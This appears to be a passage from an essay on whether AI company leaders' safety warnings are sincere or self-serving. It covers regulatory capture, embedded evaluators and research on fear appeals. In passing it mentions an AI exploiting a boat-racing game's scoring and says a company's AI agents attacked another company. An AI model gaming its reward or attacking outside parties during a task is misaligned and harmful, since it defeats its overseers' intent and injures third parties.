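Anthropic's warnings evidently didn't ruin the company, but nobody knows what it would have been worth without them. Investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion by June, and press reports before its listing mentioned up to $2 trillion. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile column, put its value at the listing at roughly $1.5 trillion.

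In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, an expert on securities law at Columbia, explained that a company's approved risk disclosures limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A company about to sell shares therefore has a legal reason to describe the dangers fully, whatever its executives believe. But that reason applies only to the documents it files with the regulator, so Amodei did not need to publish an essay as well.

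### Testing the usual defences

Executives and their supporters have four main defences. The first is that the warnings are older than the companies. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), where he calls the theories of hype, distraction and capture "clearly false". The record supports him on the main point. Musk's first warnings and Altman's 2015 blog post came before OpenAI existed, and Amodei and Clark wrote about an AI that exploited the scoring in a boat-racing game more than four years before Anthropic was founded. They can't have invented the worry to sell products that didn't exist yet.

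But Alexander goes too far when he says that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. The boat post was about a technical failure in a video game. It did not call for federal testing or limits on the pace of AI, the proposals the critics now object to. An old belief can also become useful later. If an executive has worried for ten years and then talks about it most in the month before a share sale, his record may explain why he holds the belief, but it doesn't explain why he talked about it most that month.

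The exemption for small developers is the most direct evidence against capture, because a company trying to keep newcomers out wouldn't normally propose exempting them. But the exemption doesn't help a company that has just outgrown it. If complying with a law cost every developer a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.14% for one with $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annual rate when Amodei wrote his statement. Complying with SB 53 probably costs much less, since the law mainly requires developers to publish their safety protocols. Outside testing before release would cost more.

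An exemption based on revenue doesn't address LeCun's objection, either. Large companies such as Meta develop some of the most important open models. If a law stopped these companies from publishing their models, it would hurt the startups that rely on them, even though the startups themselves were exempt.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's later proposal, under which the government could block models that fail independent safety tests. The op-ed compared the proposal to established drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. The comparison shows how a safety rule can protect existing companies. It is unfair in one respect, because a generic drug is a copy of a drug regulators have already tested, whereas a new AI model may do things no earlier model did.

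Sacks called the proposal a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive with very few companies. For example, two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners.

The defence that a company has made sacrifices is the hardest to judge from outside. Amodei gave no figure for the revenue Anthropic lost by refusing Chinese-controlled customers. The refusal could also have been strategic, because he wanted to weaken Chinese AI developers anyway and Washington was likely to approve. The political damage is easier to see. Semafor reported that by December 2025 the Trump administration viewed Anthropic as a drag on its efforts to stay ahead of China. But in his statement defending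 Anthropic, Amodei wrote that its revenue had grown sevenfold in nine months, so the quarrel wasn't driving away many customers.

Finally, scientists who don't share in the companies' profits also share the concern. Alexander cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss was 10%. Most of the 1,580 respondents were academics, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. The low response rate means the exact figures may be off, but the bias would have to be enormous for company leaders to be the only ones worried.

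The survey is a good answer to the claim that the companies made up the danger, but a poor one to the charge of capture, because researchers can fear extinction without endorsing Anthropic's preferred rules. It also doesn't show that every warning from a company is credible. Giansiracusa and Riedl, who are also academics, doubted what Anthropic said about self-improvement.

### How much a warning or a sacrifice should count

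Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why talk is weak evidence of sincerity. Let *s* be the probability that an executive is sincere before we see what he does. If a sincere executive would do it with probability *a* and a purely strategic one with probability *b*, the new probability that he is sincere is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

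In an example with invented numbers, 100 executives are sincere and 100 are strategic, so *s* starts at 50%. If 80 of the sincere executives and 60 of the strategic ones warn about catastrophe, then 80 of the 140 who warn are sincere, or about 57%. A warning should raise *s* only slightly, because most strategic executives would give one too.

Now suppose that 40 of the sincere executives and 10 of the strategic ones do something costly, such as delaying a profitable model. Of those 50, 40 are sincere, so the probability that an executive who makes such a sacrifice is sincere rises from 50% to 80%. If he also warns, and warning and sacrifice are independent within each group, it rises to 84%. If he makes no sacrifice, it falls from 50% to only 40%, because most of the sincere executives didn't make one either.

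The result depends on strategic executives rarely choosing to delay. If the delay also brought good publicity, and 30 of the strategic executives chose it instead of 10, the probability would be 57%, the same as after a warning.

On 12 September, Altman announced that OpenAI would not list in 2026, saying the safety situation made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI gave up little by announcing this, because it had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year, and the announcement embarrassed Anthropic. OpenAI's training pause and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are much better evidence of sincere concern about safety, because they held back its main products while competitors carried on. Even these aren't conclusive, because a company whose agents have just attacked another company has practical reasons to be careful.

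### Sincere and self-interested at once

An executive can believe a warning and also profit from it, and this may even be the normal case, but the calculation assumes that every executive is either sincere or strategic. A founder who thinks AI is dangerous spends money on testing and safeguards, then asks the government to require the same of everyone because he thinks it would prevent a disaster. The law costs his company the least, since it has already paid for most of what the law requires. A cynic in his position would ask for the same law, so the benefit to his company doesn't show whether a founder is sincere.

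Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest and would also steer governments towards his preferred vision if he could. Lawfare called him thoughtful but recommended "healthy skepticism" because his financial stake might affect his analysis directly or indirectly. An indirect effect doesn't require dishonesty, since someone who sincerely considers several good policies may find more reasons for those his company can accept.

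The cases where safety and profit conflict are the informative ones, and Anthropic's record in them is mixed. It resisted SB 1047, a stronger California bill than SB 53. That is some evidence against the capture theory, since a stricter law should have kept more rivals out, but also against the idea that Anthropic welcomes strict rules. The law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would leave companies liable for harm, which a company seeking protection probably wouldn't want.

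### Karpf's objection

Suppose Amodei means every word. Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, thinks that he does, and that it doesn't matter very much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry shouldn't shape its own regulation even if its leaders have good intentions. He adds that Amodei's concern clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay the listing. (Delaying it wouldn't have made any model safer by itself, though the money from a listing can pay for more training.)

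Karpf's main example is the plan to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and that monitoring doesn't work without that. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who sits at the next desk, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to upset a future employer in the meantime. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company before its fraud came to light.

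Amodei had already partly answered the charge in his essay, where he called on governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators and wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Karpf therefore overstates his case when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Other executives have also said that decisions about AI aren't theirs alone. Clark said in 2025 that the rest of the world "deserves" a vote, and Altman later wrote that society would have to decide how intelligent AI may become.

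These statements are about who should approve and enforce the rules. Karpf also asks who should write them, and the executives have kept a large role for themselves in that. Amodei proposes the tests and the waiting periods, and names METR as a suitable evaluator. Hassabis's standards body would have government oversight but industry funding, so Karpf's objection applies to it at least as strongly. A public vote on a plan drafted by the companies has some value, but the companies would still hold much of the power because they wrote the plan.

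Karpf prefers an approach that doesn't need the companies' cooperation. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. That would work for many ordinary harms but would do less about a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay. Regulators would also still need technical information that only the laboratories have.

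They can get that information without letting the laboratories choose their own inspectors. If a public levy on all frontier developers funded the evaluators, and only the government could dismiss them, Anthropic could no longer withdraw their access at will. Better pay and a waiting period before evaluators could join a laboratory would largely deal with the risk that they favor one where they hope to work. Amodei's request that governments require evaluators is compatible with all of these measures.

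## Whether audiences react as the executives assume

Many of the executives' stated reasons depend on guesses about how listeners will react. Amodei limits his praise of AI because he expects it to sound like propaganda, and he avoids prophetic language because he expects a backlash. Psychologists have tested similar guesses for decades, mostly with messages about health, crime or politics. More recently, a few researchers have run experiments with messages about AI.

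The guesses come down to four claims that evidence could contradict.

| Claim | What it recommends | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise from a seller sounds like propaganda | Say little about benefits | People believe a company's praise as readily as an independent scientist's |
| People believe a warning that goes against the speaker's interest | Warn, and show what it costs | A company head's warning persuades no better than his praise |
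| Extreme language alienates people | Use sober terms | The same warning works at least as well in dramatic language |
| Fear leads to paralysis | Warn less, or add hope | Frightened people do more than calm ones |

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In an experiment published in 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read the views of either a criminal or a respected public official, who argued for either tougher or more lenient courts. According to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, the criminal had almost no influence when he argued for leniency but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. His character and expertise were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

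Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken proposed in 1978 that listeners consider why a speaker is taking a position, and learn little from hearing it if his job or his audience would have made him take it anyway. In their experiment, a political candidate's speech in favour of protecting the environment changed more readers' minds when the candidate's background or audience had led them to expect the opposite. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook cites this work for the point that people may discount a paid expert witness or a celebrity who endorses a product.

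This evidence supports the claim about propaganda, since a chief executive who praises his own AI is in much the same position as the paid celebrity. Advertisers evidently agree, since some pay writers to pose as ordinary customers online. A Macmillan psychology textbook explains that such reviewers seem trustworthy because they appear to have no stake in the sale. But the experiments don't show that a seller should keep quiet about benefits. If a company's AI helps develop a drug and the drug passes an independent trial, patients can rely on the trial without having to trust the company.

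### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

Unlike the criminal in the 1966 experiment, who had nothing to gain from tougher courts, an AI executive may gain from saying that AI is dangerous. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that when chief executives make AI sound powerful and frightening, people are more likely to think that very few firms can be trusted to develop it. Axios wrote that this helps with fundraising but frightens consumers. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives of the 1950s, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. A tobacco executive who said that cigarettes kill would have been speaking against his interest. Readers who accept AlgorithmWatch's account will expect an AI executive to give warnings because they serve his interest,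 and by Eagly's reasoning they will discount them.

The effect of a warning depends on what the listener thinks the speaker has to gain. If Amodei says that a model could break into a bank, an investor may conclude that the model is very capable, while a bank considering buying it may see a reason to wait.

Audiences' reactions also depend on the kind of warning. "AI could end civilization" is about the future and applies to every company. OpenAI's explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was about defects in a product it had planned to sell within weeks, which is much harder to mistake for an advertisement. The experiments support the principle that people believe a speaker who argues against his interest, such as a criminal who argues for tougher courts. But they don't cover the usual AI warning, which can make the speaker's product look better by calling it dangerous. They therefore give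 executives a better reason to admit specific failures than to issue general warnings.

### Experiments that change the speaker

Testing how people react to an executive's warning would require showing several groups the same warning and changing only the speaker's name. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment that comes fairly close. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each viewed a mock post about a risk of AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network, for 40 seconds. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments. Participants then rated its credibility, their fear of AI and their trust in AI. The published description covers the design and the data but not which source people believed.

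Even a clear result would leave some doubt. With about 106 people per source, a comparison of companies with scientists would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary). It could easily miss a smaller but still important difference. People might also respond differently to a company's social media account than to a well-known person with a record of warnings.

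*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts. One was by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one was by the technologist Bill Joy, and one was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not discuss existential risk. This design can show which text worked best, but not how much the author's name contributed, because the texts made different arguments.

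### What surveys of trust measure

AI executives are not widely trusted. In a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, published in August 2026, a majority distrusted every executive on the list, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. Respondents answered the question "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to Wilkins' *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (2026). In May, the polling firm co/efficient had asked 1,566 registered voters about some of the same people. In Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), the consultancy behind that survey published net ratings, where a negative number means that more people view someone unfavourably than favourably.

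| Executive | "Don't trust" on AI, ages 18–34 (August) | Net rating, registered voters (May) |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | about 76% | −33 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 71% | −66 |
| Sam Altman | 69% | −51 |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft | 65% | −3 |

Amodei did worse than Altman and Zuckerberg in August but better than both in May. Young adults may see him differently, but differences in how the polls asked their questions could also be enough to explain the reversal. Nadella's reported figures in August, 35% trust and 65% distrust, add up to 100%, which suggests that people couldn't answer "don't know".

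Being less famous than Altman could help Amodei in the survey that reports net ratings and hurt him in the one that reports distrust. For example, an executive whom 10% of people like, 30% dislike and 60% have never heard of would have a net rating of −20. If everyone who doesn't know him picks "don't trust", his distrust figure would be 90%. A famous executive whom 30% like and 70% dislike would have a worse net rating, −40, but a lower distrust figure, 70%. Fame can't explain all the results, since Nadella is not very famous and did best in both surveys.

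Neither survey can show whether warnings earn trust. Zuckerberg's low rating may have more to do with Facebook than with AI, and nobody measured how people felt about Amodei before and after hearing his warnings. Both surveys came before the September calls for pacing. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) is dated 13 November, after those calls, but its question covers all the leaders together, so the results can't show whether people trust those who warn more than those who don't.

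The May survey suggests that no company has won a reputation for responsibility. When co/efficient asked which of eight companies people trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10%.

In a post that August, quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He doubted that any positive publicity campaign could reverse it, and said one of the few things that might was "actually curing cancer". If he is right, whether an executive talks about risks or benefits matters less than Amodei's 2024 essay implied, because many people will distrust the executive either way.

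### Whether fear paralyses people

Psychologists call a message that tries to frighten people into following a recommendation a fear appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler et al., 2015) combined 248 independent samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw a fear appeal would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if fear appeals had no effect.

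The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired. Their data also did not support the theory that strong fear works less well than moderate fear because very frightened people stop listening.

An efficacy statement tells people that they can follow a recommendation or that following it will work. Some theorists had predicted that frightening messages without such a statement would do harm, which is close to the claim about paralysis. The meta-analysis contradicted this prediction but supported a milder one, that fear appeals work better with an efficacy statement than without one. Summarizing earlier work in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) report an average effect of 0.43 for strong fear appeals with a statement.

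Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of reassurance, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Fear appeals had more influence when they included a claim that the recommended action would work. Telling people they were capable of doing it made no reliable difference.

These results weaken the case for avoiding the subject of catastrophe for fear of paralysing people. They are easier to reconcile with Amodei's view, since he argued only that fear alone doesn't motivate people enough. But his remedy was hope, which differs from an efficacy statement explaining how an action reduces a danger. A health campaign, for example, tells people that a vaccine prevents tetanus, not how wonderful life will be without it. The evidence supports explaining how outside testing or a slower pace would reduce the danger from AI, but it doesn't cover promises of longer lives.

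*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites critics who say that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Effects also vary widely across the individual studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined. In one, with 42 people in each comparison, the effect was −0.55 with a low-efficacy message and 0.64 with a high-efficacy one. In another, with 40 in each, a frightening message did slightly better without any efficacy statement (1.42) than with both kinds (1.22). An average over hundreds of samples is more reliable than either result, but an executive can't assume that a particular warning will have the average effect.

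There are also good reasons to doubt that the average carries over to AI:

- Doctors know that the tetanus vaccine works. Nobody knows how much a 60-day wait between AI models would lower the risk of catastrophe, so an honest executive can't offer the same assurance.
- Fear appeals did better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than something they have to keep doing. Signing a petition is a single act, but political pressure on AI companies would have to last for years.
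- Many of the studies measured reactions on the same day, and only 71 of the 248 measured fear directly.

The speaker may also matter. In a 1975 study by Fukada, included in the meta-analysis, a fear appeal had an effect of 0.89 when it combined a credible source with a high-efficacy message, and −0.19 when it had neither. A credible source with a low-efficacy message still had an effect of 0.58. Of two later studies in the meta-analysis that compared sources, one found that credibility helped and the other, which was much smaller, found that it didn't. If warnings about AI work as they did in Fukada's study, a distrusted executive would do better to let someone else deliver them.

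### How people react to warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep the tone the same across topics.

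Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The evidence was weaker on a ten-point scale. A few headlines can thus make people somewhat more worried, but participants were far from panicked, and they still rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as more likely.

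Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present dangers, as Sarah Shoker and other critics say it does. They found no consistent evidence of that. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The difference disappeared in the larger third study. Shoker could still be right about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Although a member of the public can worry about both kinds of danger at once, a minister with time for only one AI bill may have to choose between them.

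However, people who worry don't necessarily act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people. The researchers, who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, also noted that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to AI.

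They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. The lack of personal experience seems the most plausible, given what the searches show. The explanation about death has less support. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions, using 89 samples in which the message included the word "death", and the results supported none of them.

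A theme can also rank last in a test without putting anyone off. An executive who believes that AI could kill everyone can talk about jobs too, but it would be dishonest to talk only about jobs because that theme tests better.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a very blunt warning about AI. In March 2026, Harvard University hosted an event about it with a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

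This suggests that extreme language doesn't repel everyone, but the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and people put off by the title probably didn't attend. There was also no comparison group, so the discussion may have persuaded people more than the wording did.

None of these studies tests Amodei's claim about extreme language. He accepts that people should hear about extinction, but objects to religious or science-fiction tones and to demands that go beyond the evidence. To test that, researchers would have to give one group a sober warning and another a prophetic version with the same facts and request. Hoes and Gilardi deliberately kept the tone constant, and the Harvard audience heard only one event. Amodei also blames sensational voices for a backlash among policymakers that developed over about two years. An experiment that shows headlines to members of the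 public for a few minutes cannot confirm or refute that.
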